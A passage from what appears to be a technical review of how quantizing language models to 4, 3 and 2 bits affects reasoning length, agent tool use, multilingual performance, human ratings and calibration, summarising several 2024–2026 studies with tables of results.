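*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) directly compared losses on reasoning tasks with losses on general ones such as HellaSwag and PIQA. At 4 bits, neither kind of task consistently lost more. With GPTQ, Qwen3-4B lost 0.9 points on reasoning and 3.0 on general tasks, but with round-to-nearest it lost 11.3 on reasoning and gained 1.7 on general tasks. At 3 bits, the same model lost 5.4 to 26.8 points on reasoning, depending on the method, but only 1.0 to 3.3 on general tasks. The 3-bit result agrees with the scaling formula of Zhou and colleagues, in which reasoning was the ability most sensitive to lost bits.

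Quantization doesn't always hurt reasoning more than general tasks. Qwen3-30B, quantized to 3 bits with GPTQ, lost 0.1 points on reasoning and 1.7 on general tasks. The samples were small, with 100 questions per benchmark except AIME, which had 30, so a single AIME problem changes that score by 3.3 points.

Quantized models often wrote more before answering, even when they answered correctly. The table shows the average increase in reasoning tokens across six benchmarks.

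| Method | Qwen3-4B, 4-bit | Qwen3-4B, 3-bit | Qwen3-30B, 4-bit | Qwen3-30B, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 12% | 49% | 4% | 19% |
| AWQ | 8% | 276% | 14% | 33% |
| HQQ | 6% | 292% | 4% | 60% |

Liu and colleagues had reported that 4-bit weights did not lengthen the output, but that 3-bit weights did, especially in small models. The two papers' results differ less than their titles suggest, because a 5% increase is hard to tell from none. Lian and colleagues also had the models always choose the most probable next token, which can make a reasoning model get stuck repeating itself, so some of the largest increases may come from repetition.

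Extra tokens take time. Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds to complete one benchmark at full precision and 292 seconds at 4 bits, although the 4-bit version produced each token faster. Extra tokens also matter for compute estimates that lower the number of bits but leave the number of operations unchanged. A model that writes nearly four times as many tokens at 3 bits does nearly four times as many operations, or more, to reach its answers.

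### Right answers that the model abandons

Longer chains might be harmless checking, or they might cause some of the errors. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) sorted a model's wrong answers into types, using GPT-5 as a judge after checking that it agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. In one type, which they call overthinking, the model reaches the right answer, then expresses doubt, starts again and never returns to that answer.

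The paper's headline figure, that overthinking accounts for up to 52% of failures, comes from the extreme case, a model with 1.5 billion weights rounded to 3 bits with AWQ. Its score on MATH-500 fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and its average reasoning chain grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. The other two aggressive settings did less damage. Some totals here are calculated from the published scores.

| Version of the 1.5B model | Wrong answers out of 500 | Of these, overthinking | Share |
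|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 72 | 19 | 26% |
| 3-bit weights, GPTQ | 142 | 39 | 27% |
| 4-bit weights, activations and cache, FlatQuant | 168 | 64 | 38% |
| 3-bit weights, AWQ | 265 | 139 | 52% |

With GPTQ, overthinking errors, in which the model reaches the right answer but doesn't keep it, grew only in proportion to other errors. With AWQ, they made up 120 of the 193 additional wrong answers, or 62%. Other errors also more than doubled with AWQ, from 53 to 126.

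A longer chain is also more likely to contain the right answer by luck, since a model that tries ten candidates will sometimes include the correct one. In some of the 139 cases, the model may have reached the right answer this way and had no good reason to stop there.

Lotfi and colleagues looked for where quantization changes the reasoning by giving the original and the 3-bit AWQ model the same text up to each point and comparing their probabilities for the next token. They averaged the KL divergence between the two distributions for each token that the quantized model chose. Divergence was largest for words that open a new line of thought, such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and smallest for mathematical symbols and formatting. It also closely tracked the original model's uncertainty, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

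This suggests that rounding disturbs decisions about what to do next more than the calculations themselves, but it doesn't prove that the calculations are intact. Most symbols in a worked equation are almost fully determined by what comes before, so both models give them a probability near 1 and the divergence can hardly be large. A rare wrong digit would barely change the average divergence, just as a few lost facts barely change perplexity.

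In a second experiment, Lotfi and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by lowering the scores of 50 hesitation words at every step, which made the model less likely to write them. This involves no training and cannot add mathematical knowledge. The 3-bit AWQ model's overthinking errors fell from 139 to 58, and its MATH-500 score rose from 47.0% to 61.2%. Penalising 50 random words had almost no effect.

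So the model still had part of the ability but had not used it. But the penalty recovered only 14 of the 39 points lost, and Lotfi and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that worked best in each setting, which makes the gain look somewhat larger. Full-precision models also improved a little with the penalty, so not all of the gain came from repairing rounding damage. In QwQ-32B, quantization to 3 bits had lowered the average score on five benchmarks by 6.1 points, and the penalty recovered only 0.7.

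The comparison with Liu and colleagues also shows how much such averages vary. Both groups used FlatQuant to round the weights, activations and cache of the same 14-billion-weight distilled model to 4 bits, but one measured a loss of 4.5 points and the other measured no loss.

### Agents that make more errors but finish as many tasks

An agent is a language model that acts through tools. It calls a program to look up a record, change a setting or run some code, then uses the result to choose its next action. Because it gets a result after each action, it has more chances to correct its errors than a model that writes a single answer.

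In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which the agent handles requests from a simulated customer. The benchmark has retail and telecom versions, with 114 tasks each. In the telecom version, the customer also has tools, such as phone settings, which the agent can ask them to use but cannot use itself. The researchers ran every task four times at each precision. They rounded only the agent's weights and left activations and cache at 16 bits.

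Quantizing weights to 4 bits did not detectably reduce task completion in any of ten combinations of model and version. Gemma-4-31B completed 66.7% of telecom tasks at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits. But the share of its tool calls that named a tool missing from its list rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Nearly all of these tools were available to the customer rather than the agent. The agent kept trying to switch on airplane mode itself instead of asking the customer to do it.

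If every such call made the task fail and the calls were independent, an agent making seven calls at these rates would succeed 22% of the time at full precision and 3% at 4 bits. The real scores were three times as high at full precision and twenty times as high at 4 bits, because a wrong call on this benchmark only returns an error message. The agent recovered at the same rate, 55%, at both precisions, but it made 3.64 failed calls per conversation at 4 bits, compared with 1.45 at full precision.

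The benchmark stops a conversation only after ten failed calls, and this allowance absorbs most of the damage. Jang and colleagues went back through the logs and counted as failures all conversations that exceeded a stricter limit:

| Failed calls allowed | Gap between 16-bit and 4-bit success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 7.5 points |
| 2 | 16.7 points |

This is a projection from existing conversations, and nobody has rerun the benchmark with the stricter limits. The error allowance also explains only part of the small gap in overall scores. The 4-bit agent used up all ten errors in 46 of 456 conversations, compared with 5 for the original, and scored zero in all 46. The overall gap was still only 1.3 points, so the original would probably have failed many of those conversations too.

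Most of the other models escaped. These are the telecom results:

| Model | Tasks completed, 16-bit | Tasks completed, 4-bit | Calls to unlisted tools, 16-bit | Calls to unlisted tools, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.7% | 65.4% | 19.51% | 38.26% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 54.2% | 50.7% | 19.26% | 23.05% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 96.3% | 96.9% | 0.38% | 0.47% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B | 98.2% | 96.3% | 0.04% | 0.26% |
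| Qwen-3.5-27B | 98.2% | 96.3% | 0.26% | 1.21% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 91.6% | 95.2% | 0.61% | 0.43% |

The rise was statistically significant only for Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.5-27B, and it was tiny for Qwen-3.5-27B. Neither Qwen-3.6 model got significantly worse on either version of the benchmark. With 8-bit weights, no model made significantly more of these calls on the telecom tasks.

Jang and colleagues conclude that quantization amplifies errors a model already makes and creates almost no new ones. Of the 1,646 wrong tool calls by the 4-bit Gemma-4-31B, only three named a tool that the full-precision model had never wrongly called. Quantization therefore has little to amplify in a model that hardly ever makes the error at full precision. But a model that does make the error won't necessarily get much worse when quantized. Gemma-4-26B-A4B began with almost the same error rate as Gemma-4-31B,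 and its rate barely changed.

Their explanation is that rounding changes the outcome of decisions that were already close, which matches the evidence on flips and on words like "Wait". They had not recorded the probabilities needed to confirm this. They could test whether errors instead build up as a conversation grows. In that case, the 4-bit agent should fall further behind the original in later turns. But it made between 1.3 and 2.0 times as many errors as the original throughout, with no upward trend.

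As a remedy, Jang and colleagues had the software show the agent its list of tools again after each failed call and ask it to correct the call. Calls to unlisted tools fell from 38.3% to 2.9%, and the 4-bit agent completed 71.3% of tasks, compared with 68.9% for the original with the same help. The quantized model could still use the right tools when it was shown the list again.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) found a similar change in agents that write and test programs, although the score barely changed. A 4-bit AWQ version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B succeeded in 25 of 345 attempts at competition problems, compared with 27 for the original. But the original had solved 17 of its 27 without running any code, while the 4-bit version ran code before every success. This could mean that the 4-bit version no longer got programs right the first time, or equally that it had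 become more likely to test them, which would not be a loss.

None of the four models showed a statistically significant loss of accuracy, but the test could have missed a large one, because all the models scored so low that even a big relative loss involved few problems. The 32-billion-weight model's accuracy dropped from 13.9% to 10.7% with AWQ, a loss of almost a quarter of its successes, and this was just short of significant.

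### Long tasks at 3 bits and below

The clearest case of a hidden loss comes from much longer tasks. DeepSWE is a set of 113 software-engineering tasks that take an agent an average of about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes each. In *NariQ*, Kim (2026) collected results for many quantized versions of Qwen3.8-27B. One published 3-bit file, made with GSQ-RCO, scored 96.9% on AIME problems, against 97.7% for the original, but it solved only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks as the original.

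A good score on AIME problems does not guarantee good performance over an agent's working session, even though the problems require long reasoning. If the whole loss came from extra fatal errors spread evenly over 150 calls, then by the compounding formula the quantized agent would need to make only one extra fatal error in every 325 calls.

Kim then made new files at 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0 bits per weight. The method rotates the weights, stores them in a compact code and gives more bits to the more sensitive parts of the network. Kim tuned it on sessions in which the original model worked as an agent, and counted errors only on the tokens that model had written. Most other methods are tuned on different kinds of text, and many use short passages from the web.

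The 3.0-bit and 2.5-bit files solved 47 and 46 DeepSWE tasks, the original solved 44, and the 2.0-bit file solved 33. So 3 bits per weight were enough for this model, and the earlier loss came from how the other file had used them. The margin of error in Kim's results still allows a modest loss of about 4 points at 3.0 bits or 6 at 2.5 in the share of new tests passed, a measure that gives partial credit.

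Kim also measured KL divergence from the original on agent sessions. Ten files have both this figure and a DeepSWE result:

| File | Bits per weight | KL on agent sessions | DeepSWE tasks solved, compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| NariQ 3.0 | 3.00 | 0.0063 | 107% |
| NariQ 2.5 | 2.50 | 0.0117 | 105% |
| Unsloth Q2_K_XL | 2.85 | 0.0275 | 72% |
| GSQ-RCO IQ3_XXS | 3.00 | 0.0276 | 63% |
| NariQ 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.0284 | 75% |
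| GSQ-RCO IQ2_S | 2.75 | 0.0435 | 61% |
| Unsloth IQ2_S | 2.50 | 0.0453 | 54% |
| EXL3 2.20 | 2.91 | 0.0484 | 24% |
| Unsloth IQ2_XS | 2.27 | 0.0593 | 32% |
| GSQ-RCO IQ2_XS | 2.50 | 0.0623 | 42% |

Ranking the files by divergence gives nearly the same order as ranking them by tasks solved, with a rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.15 for bits per weight. Testers can therefore detect this kind of loss with a measurement that takes little compute, if they make it on the right text. However, Kim tested the three NariQ files with different agent software from that used by Unsloth, a company that publishes quantized models, for the other seven. Among those seven alone, the correlation with divergence is 0.86.

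The losses were small or absent near 4 bits. Unsloth's own 4.16-bit file solved 90% as many DeepSWE tasks as the original, and its 3.80-bit file solved 93% as many. Kim also cites a test in which an NVFP4 version solved at least as many tasks as the original.

Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, set out to test whether agents fail at a higher precision than ordinary benchmarks would suggest. The agents received 67 requests in Polish and had to answer them with English-language weather tools. These are the shares of tasks that three models completed in GGUF formats from Q8_0 (8-bit) down to Q2_K (2-bit), in percent:

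| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 80.6 | 83.6 | 74.6 | 53.7 | 71.6 | 4.5 |
| Bielik 7B | 44.8 | 46.3 | 52.2 | 50.7 | 46.3 | 14.9 |
| PLLuM 8B | 19.4 | 17.9 | 10.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 1.5 |

All three models collapsed between the 3-bit and 2-bit formats rather than declining steadily. The larger Bielik's dip at 4 bits was not significant after Prejzner removed duplicate tasks and corrected for the number of comparisons. The original question remains open because Prejzner did not measure the models' general ability at each precision. The collapse may happen at more than 2 bits per weight, since Q2_K uses more bits than its name suggests.

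At Q2_K, the larger Bielik model usually answered immediately without calling any tool, giving an invented temperature or reporting an alert it had not sent. The smaller one typically continued for several steps before it failed.

An early version of this test seemed to show the break between 4 and 3 bits because of a fault in the answer key. Some correct answers had two decimal places, so a model that sensibly rounded a figure along the way failed the task. After Prejzner rewrote those answers, the break moved to between 3 and 2 bits.

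### How tasks, prompts and scoring change the result

The effect of 4-bit rounding on agents also depends on the kind of task. In *QuantClaw*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six models with 9 to 744 billion weights on 104 agent tasks of 24 types, first at the precision developers normally use to serve them and then in the 4-bit format NVFP4. The total score fell by at most 5.3%, and it rose slightly for two of the three largest models. Scores fell most on code, compliance, terminal and safety tasks, and held steady or improved on research, retrieval, comprehension and analysis.

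Zhang and colleagues suggest that the first group depends on exact decisions and the second tolerates approximation. That is plausible, since one wrong character can break a command but rarely spoils a summary. But there were only about four tasks per type, so the ranking of types could easily change in another test, and they treat it as a trend rather than a firm conclusion.

An earlier comparison supports the same conclusion. According to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), Dong and colleagues (2025) found that 4-bit models lost 1% to 3% at planning workflows and using tools, but 10% to 15% in real-world applications.

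Some reports of severe damage deserve little weight. *Towards Efficient Agents* (Lin, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) states that 8-bit rounding cut an agent's success rate from 88.2% to 61.7%, but it does not name the model or the rounding method. The starting score is implausibly high for that benchmark in 2025, and the reported drop conflicts with nearly every other 8-bit result.

The result of even a careful comparison can reverse when small details of the test change. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, studied how agents respond when a tool fails once but would work on a second try. Hu compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on twenty order-processing tasks, using five sets of instructions. On tasks that both versions of Qwen could do when nothing failed, the 4-bit version's recovery rate was 50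 percentage points higher under one set of instructions, while the 8-bit version's was 35 points higher under another.

For Llama, a single set of instructions could support three different conclusions:

- When Hu scored each version on the tasks that it could do without a fault, 4-bit led by 17.5 points. But the 8-bit version could do 19 of the 20 tasks and the 4-bit version only 10, so the two scores covered different work.
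- On the nine tasks that both could do, there was no difference.
- On all twenty tasks, with a zero for any that a version could not do even without a fault, 8-bit led by 28.3 points.

The last result reversed when Hu scored the answers more strictly. The instructions required a plain number, but the 8-bit Llama often submitted a calculation such as "200.0 * 0.5", which the scoring program had been working out and accepting. When Hu rescored the same logs and rejected these answers, the 8-bit version went from 28.3 points ahead to 15 points behind.

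Twenty similar tasks and two small models are too few to establish how often such reversals happen, but the results show that a gap of 20 or 30 points between precisions in a small agent test may come from the instructions or the scoring program. Hu recommends comparing both versions on the same tasks under several prompts, and publishing the scoring rules with the result.

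## Tests in many languages and ratings by human judges

In Hu's agent tests, changing the scoring rules reversed the result. Human raters don't depend on such rules, and they may notice damage that no answer key covers. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) used both automatic tests and human raters. For a 4-bit model answering in Japanese, the automatic scores fell by an average of 1.7%, while human raters reported a drop of 16.0%. The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that automatic tests miss about nine-tenths of the damage.

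### Where the two Japanese figures come from

Marchisio and colleagues tested four models with 8 to 103 billion weights in ten main languages, and tested some of the models in up to 23. Human raters compared versions of only the largest model, in English, French, Spanish, Japanese and Korean. Both Japanese figures are for that model with 4-bit GPTQ weights.

The 1.7% is the average of six percentage changes:

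| Japanese test | Change in score |
|---|---|
| School mathematics (MGSM) | −7.9% |
| MMLU, machine-translated | −2.5% |
| Replying in the language of the prompt | −1.2% |
| Translating into English | −0.7% |
| Replying in a requested language | −0.3% |
| Translating from English | +2.6% |

The loss in mathematics is almost five times the average loss. Two of the tests lower that average because they check only whether the reply is in the right language, and the model passed them more than 90% of the time at both precisions.

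For the human comparison, native-level speakers saw a prompt and two replies in random order, one from the original model and one from the quantized model. They rated each reply on a five-point scale and then said which they preferred. They could declare a tie, but the instructions discouraged it. There were 150 prompts, which Marchisio and colleagues had designed to be harder than public benchmarks. The 4-bit model won 42.0% of the Japanese comparisons, a figure that appears to count each tie as half a win. They then rescaled the win rate:

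relative change = (win rate − 50) ÷ 50 = (42.0 − 50) ÷ 50 = −16.0%

If there were no ties, the raters preferred the original on 87 prompts and the 4-bit model on 63. A win rate measures how often one reply is better, not by how much, so the formula would give −100% if quantization made every reply very slightly worse and the raters always noticed.

Test scores can be put on nearly the same scale as the human ratings. If each mathematics problem is treated as a comparison, which a model wins when it alone gets the answer right and which is otherwise a tie, the formula gives exactly the difference between the two accuracies. Accuracy in Japanese fell from 63.0% to 58.0% in mathematics and from 64.4% to 62.8% on MMLU, so the comparable figures are −5.0% and −1.6%. The human figure is about three times the loss in mathematics, rather than nine times the average.

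### How much of the human result is chance

With 150 comparisons and few ties, the rescaled figure has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the Japanese result is only about two standard errors from zero. The ratings of the 8-bit version give a rough check on this, because 8-bit weights barely changed the automatic scores. The easier prompts in this table come from Dolly, a public collection of instructions.

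| Weights and prompts | French | Spanish | Japanese | Korean | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, harder prompts | −7.4% | +0.6% | +7.4% | −12.0% | −4.0% |
| 8-bit, easier prompts | +0.6% | −5.4% | +12.0% | 0.0% | −6.0% |
| 4-bit, harder prompts | −16.6% | −4.6% | −16.0% | −4.6% | −7.4% |
| 4-bit, easier prompts | −9.4% | −1.4% | +2.6% | −8.0% | −10.0% |

The 8-bit results range from −12.0% to +12.0%, about the spread expected from chance alone. On the easier prompts, raters slightly preferred the 4-bit model's Japanese. But nine of the ten 4-bit results are negative, and their average of −7.5% would be almost three standard errors below zero if the results were independent. They aren't fully independent, because the languages share translated prompts. The raters probably still detected a real loss at 4 bits, but its size in any one language is very uncertain.

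Marchisio and colleagues also had GPT-4 and a reward model compare the replies that the human raters had compared. On the harder prompts, averaged over the four languages other than English, the 4-bit model scored −10.5% with human raters, −12.1% with GPT-4 and −7.7% with the reward model. So most of the gap between the automatic tests and the human raters probably comes from the harder, open-ended prompts and the pairwise comparison, rather than from flaws that only people notice. The three judges agreed less on individual languages. For Spanish, the model scored −4.6% with human raters, −16.6% with GPT-4 and +2.0% with the reward model.

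### What human raters notice and what they miss

Human judges are most clearly needed to rate the quality of replies in languages such as Bashkir or Yoruba. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared model judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language, though it did not test quantization. The native speakers' grammar scores for two models differed by 1.78 points, while the model judges' scores differed by only 0.76. The model judges' scores for correctness of language did not correlate significantly with the native speakers' scores. Model judges could therefore miss damage from quantization to a model's writing in such a language, and multiple-choice tests would not measure that damage at all.

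Human preferences are noisy when two replies are about equally good, as replies from a model and its quantized copy usually are. *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* (2026) had three native speakers judge each pair of replies from speech models. When the two systems were of similar quality, the speakers often disagreed, and their consensus matched a model judge's choice only 52.4% of the time. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), which tested explanations written by quantized models, had at least two of its 48 annotators rate each explanation. Marchisio and colleagues don't report how many raters judged each pair or how much the raters agreed.

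Raters may also respond to style, so if quantization makes replies longer or less confident, preferences can change even when accuracy does not. A rater who doesn't look up a date won't notice that it is wrong, so preference tests are a poor way to find rare facts that the model has lost. Marchisio and colleagues report which reply the raters preferred but not why, so the drop could reflect worse Japanese, worse reasoning or a change of tone.

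Automatic scores can also overstate damage. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights on harmful requests. At 4 bits, the models refused less often, as measured by a keyword search. But when two human annotators labeled the replies, the rise in those that actually complied was only about half to two-thirds as large as the drop in refusals.

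### Which languages lose most

The automatic tests in Marchisio and colleagues' study show larger losses in languages that do not use the Latin alphabet. With 4-bit GPTQ weights, the 35-billion-weight model lost an average of 0.4% in five Latin-script languages and 1.5% in Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese, excluding mathematics. With a cruder 4-bit method that uses one scale for a whole column of weights, the largest model lost 0.7% in the Latin-script languages and 1.9% in the others. The human raters found no such gap. On the harder prompts, the 4-bit model scored −10.6% in French and Spanish and −10.3% in Japanese and Korean.

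Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, tested translation between English and 55 other languages, using five models and four quantization methods. They scored the translations with COMET, a program trained to predict human judgments. These are scores for translation from English, before and after rounding to 4-bit NF4:

| Model | Japanese | French | Polish | Bengali | Malayalam | Zulu |
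|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 80.4 → 79.6 | 74.2 → 73.3 | 64.7 → 61.5 | 50.1 → 45.9 | 35.9 → 32.3 | 27.3 → 24.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7 → 85.4 | 80.8 → 80.0 | 78.6 → 77.6 | 76.1 → 74.0 | 57.9 → 55.1 | 42.0 → 43.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.1 → 86.8 | 81.7 → 81.5 | 81.8 → 81.4 | 80.0 → 79.6 | 65.4 → 64.5 | 54.9 → 51.9 |

A COMET point doesn't mean the same thing in every language, so Marie and Fujita don't average across languages, and comparisons between them are only rough. COMET can also give high scores to text that isn't a translation. Still, the losses in Japanese are consistently small, while Zulu, which uses the Latin alphabet, has the largest loss in the 32-billion-weight model. At 2 bits, the differences between languages are too large to be explained by differences in the scale. In the Q2_K format, Qwen3-8B lost about 2 points in Japanese and French but about 17 in Bengali and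 Malayalam.

In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, Soualhi (2026) tested newer but very small models, also with NF4. The questions came from a reduced version of a multilingual benchmark with ten options per question, so guessing scores 10%. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the eight languages.

| Model | English | Chinese | Japanese | Russian | Arabic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
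| Gemma 4 E2B | 57.3 → 52.4 | 39.6 → 39.5 | 49.2 → 44.2 | 51.4 → 44.7 | 36.9 → 36.2 | 35.9 → 30.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65.5 → 61.2 | 54.4 → 50.3 | 59.0 → 53.2 | 58.5 → 52.9 | 48.6 → 37.2 | 49.2 → 42.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 50.3 → 44.9 | 44.9 → 36.4 | 34.9 → 27.4 | 23.6 → 7.5 | 34.7 → 27.2 | 11.1 → 1.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 66.0 → 66.2 | 61.9 → 58.3 | 59.0 → 55.1 | 61.2 → 62.8 | 55.4 → 52.7 | 29.9 → 23.0 |

Swahili, another Latin-script language, lost more points than Chinese or Japanese in all four models. Some scores fell below 10% because the models stopped giving a valid option letter, so part of the loss comes from badly formatted answers. In Hindi, both Qwen models scored below 4% even at full precision, so their Hindi results are useless for measuring the loss from quantization.

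Soualhi argues that each model family has its own weak scripts, citing the larger Gemma's drop of 11.4 points in Arabic, but the smaller Gemma lost only 0.7 points. Soualhi also found that Qwen 3.5 4B lost 11.65 points on commonsense questions translated into Swahili but only 1 point on questions written in Swahili, and infers that quantization damages a hidden step in which the model translates into English. This evidence is weak because each set had only about 100 questions, judging from the percentages, and the models chose their words partly at random. Soualhi also turned off the models' thinking modes, and leaving them on might have recovered some of the losses.

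### Why studies disagree about scripts

Mekala and colleagues found no consistent difference between Latin and non-Latin scripts in their 26-language retrieval test. At 4 bits, GPTQ did slightly more damage in non-Latin scripts, but NF4 did more in Latin ones.

The choice of languages in each group may explain much of the disagreement. Marchisio and colleagues' Latin group for the Command models consisted of German, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese, which all have plenty of text online. Mekala and colleagues tested languages including Swahili and Sesotho, which use the Latin alphabet but have far less text online. In Marchisio and colleagues' study, almost every language with little training data had a non-Latin script, so an effect of training data would look like an effect of script.

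The tasks also differ, since finding a marked string in a long text requires much less command of a language than solving a problem or translating a sentence in it. The averages also depend on a few models. In Mekala and colleagues' results, NF4 lowered scores by 14 points in well-resourced languages other than English, 8.4 in poorly resourced ones and no more than 4.6 in English. But the 59-point drop for Llama 3.1 70B would by itself lower a five-model average by about 12 points. With AWQ and GPTQ, no language group lost more than 4.7 points. Mekala and colleagues also found no consistent difference between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages.

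### Training data and low starting scores

The companies that made the models Marchisio and colleagues tested have not published how much text they used in each language, so the researchers used the amount in mC4, a public collection of web text, as a stand-in. Across nine languages, this amount accounted for 24% of the variation in losses with 8-bit weights and 63% with the cruder 4-bit method. Nine languages are too few to separate the effect of data from that of script, especially as Korean, Chinese and Arabic have the least text of the nine. The losses in Swahili and Zulu are better evidence that data matters more than script.

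Marie and Fujita found that languages with lower scores before quantization tended to lose more. This is hard to distinguish from an effect of training data, because a model trained on little text in a language will usually score low in it from the start. Either explanation would also fit the evidence on flips, since a model that is weak in a language probably has more cases where its top options are almost equally likely.

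Neither explains every result. Before quantization, the 35-billion-weight model had similar mathematics scores in English (58.5%) and German (56.6%). With 4-bit GPTQ weights, it lost 1.3 points in English and 9.4 in German, although German has the second-largest amount of text of the nine languages. In the 103-billion-weight model, the English score fell slightly more than the German score.

Losses measured in percentage points can also hide differences between languages. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, rounded the weights of two 3-billion-weight models to 3 bits and tested the models on a multilingual version of MMLU. Qwen2.5-3B lost similar amounts in English (22.9 points), Japanese (21.4) and Korean (21.9). But when the 25% expected from guessing is subtracted from each score, the model kept 42% of its original score in English, 21% in Japanese and 12% in Korean.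 In this case perplexity was a better warning sign than the raw loss of accuracy, because it rose to 1.35 times its original value in English, 3.04 times in Japanese and 3.49 times in Korean.

### Tokens per word

Tokenizers often split words in languages other than English into more pieces, so small errors on each token could compound within a word. Soualhi suggests this as an explanation for the smaller Qwen 3.5 model's 16.1-point fall in Russian. But the larger model gained 1.6 points, though it presumably splits Russian words in the same way. The answers in that test were also single tokens, so errors could compound only while the model read the question. Splitting words may still matter in long replies, but none of these studies isolates its effect by changing only the tokenizer.

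### English calibration text

Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ tune their rounding on sample text, called calibration text. This text is usually English, so the rounding may preserve performance in English by sacrificing it in other languages. Thomas sees the much larger rise in perplexity outside English as a sign of this, but used only English calibration text and so could not test the explanation.

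Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026), in *Calibrating Beyond English*, varied the language of the calibration text and kept its length fixed. They rounded models with 7 and 8 billion weights to 4 bits and measured perplexity in ten languages. Most other calibration texts gave lower average perplexity than English, and mixtures of languages worked best. The largest improvement was 3.52 points, for Llama 3.1 8B with GPTQ. With AWQ, the same model's perplexity fell only from 14.88 to 14.64.

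The gains on tasks were smaller. With GPTQ, calibration text in a mixture of languages raised Llama's average on multilingual MMLU from 48.9% to 50.5%, each with a standard error of about 1.1 points. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the average rose by only 0.03 points. Swahili calibration text lowered the MMLU average to 44.3%. Chimoto and colleagues suggest that the Swahili text produced a narrower range of activations than occurs in use, so the rounding handled larger values badly.

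Two other experiments found that the calibration language had little effect at 4 bits. Marie and Fujita calibrated Llama-3.1-8B on English or Bengali, and translation scores in French and Bengali differed by no more than 0.2 points, although Bengali text helped at 2 bits. Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, calibrated a 70-billion-weight Llama model on English, Norwegian or Malayalam. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant difference on English or Norwegian questions, even in a 2-bit format. Despite its title, the paper does not test whether quantization reduced performance more in Norwegian than in English.

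English calibration can't be the main cause of all these differences, because NF4 uses no calibration text but still reduced performance more in Bengali, Malayalam and Swahili than in Japanese for most of the models tested. English calibration probably matters more at 2 or 3 bits than at 4.

Thomas also tried to repair the 3-bit models without quantizing them again, by adding a small correction for each language, trained on 256 text samples. In the Llama model, the corrections reversed 69% of the rise in perplexity on average but recovered only 17% of the lost accuracy. When Thomas corrected only the first half of that model's layers, perplexity improved further on the four languages tested, but the share of lost accuracy recovered fell to 9.5%.

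## Noise experiments and theory on where the damage falls

Thomas's attempts to repair quantized models suggest that perplexity and accuracy depend on different parts of the rounding error. Researchers can test this by replacing the error with artificial noise of the same size. If the noise does the same harm, only the error's size matters, and the width of the rounding step predicts the damage. Otherwise, two methods with equally large errors can preserve different abilities.

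### Predicting damage from the size of the error

The standard approximation is:

increase in loss ≈ sum over all coordinates j of Fⱼ × εⱼ²

The loss is the logarithm of perplexity. A coordinate is one number in a vector of activations, and εⱼ is the error that rounding adds to it. Fⱼ, the sensitivity of the loss to that coordinate, is the squared slope of the loss with respect to it, averaged over many tokens. Doubling every error quadruples the predicted damage.

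Sathyanarayanan and Xu derive the formula from a Taylor expansion of the loss and list the terms it drops. The first terms in the expansion are slope times error for each coordinate. They average to zero if the error is unrelated to the slope, as with random noise. They may not cancel for rounding errors, because the original value completely determines each error. The next terms are for curvature, with one for each coordinate and one for each pair of coordinates. The formula drops the pair terms and estimates the remaining curvature from the squared slope.

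Dropping the pairs matters when errors are correlated. Suppose the loss rises by (ε₁ + ε₂)² and both errors have size 0.1. The rise is 0.04 if they have the same sign and zero if they have opposite signs. The formula keeps only ε₁² + ε₂², so it gives 0.02 in both cases, which is the correct average if the signs are random. With 1,000 coordinates whose errors all had the same size and sign, the loss would rise 1,000 times as much as the formula predicts.

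### Rounding compared with noise of the same size

Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested the formula on the residual stream, the running vector that each block of a model reads and adds to. They rounded this vector after a single block and left the rest of the model unchanged. In a second version, they replaced the rounding error with Gaussian noise of the same power in each coordinate. In a third, they kept the size of each rounding error but chose its sign at random. According to the formula, all three versions should do equal damage.

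The table shows the share of original accuracy that remained on two tasks made of random tokens. In the copying task, a token appears a second time and the model must give the token that followed it the first time. In the retrieval task, the model must recall which value was paired with a key. The figures are medians over four models and three depths.

| Change to one block's output | Copying | Retrieval |
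|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.681 | 0.272 |
| Rounding to 3 bits | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Gaussian noise as large as the 3-bit error | 0.681 | 0.219 |
| 3-bit error with random signs | 0.695 | 0.188 |
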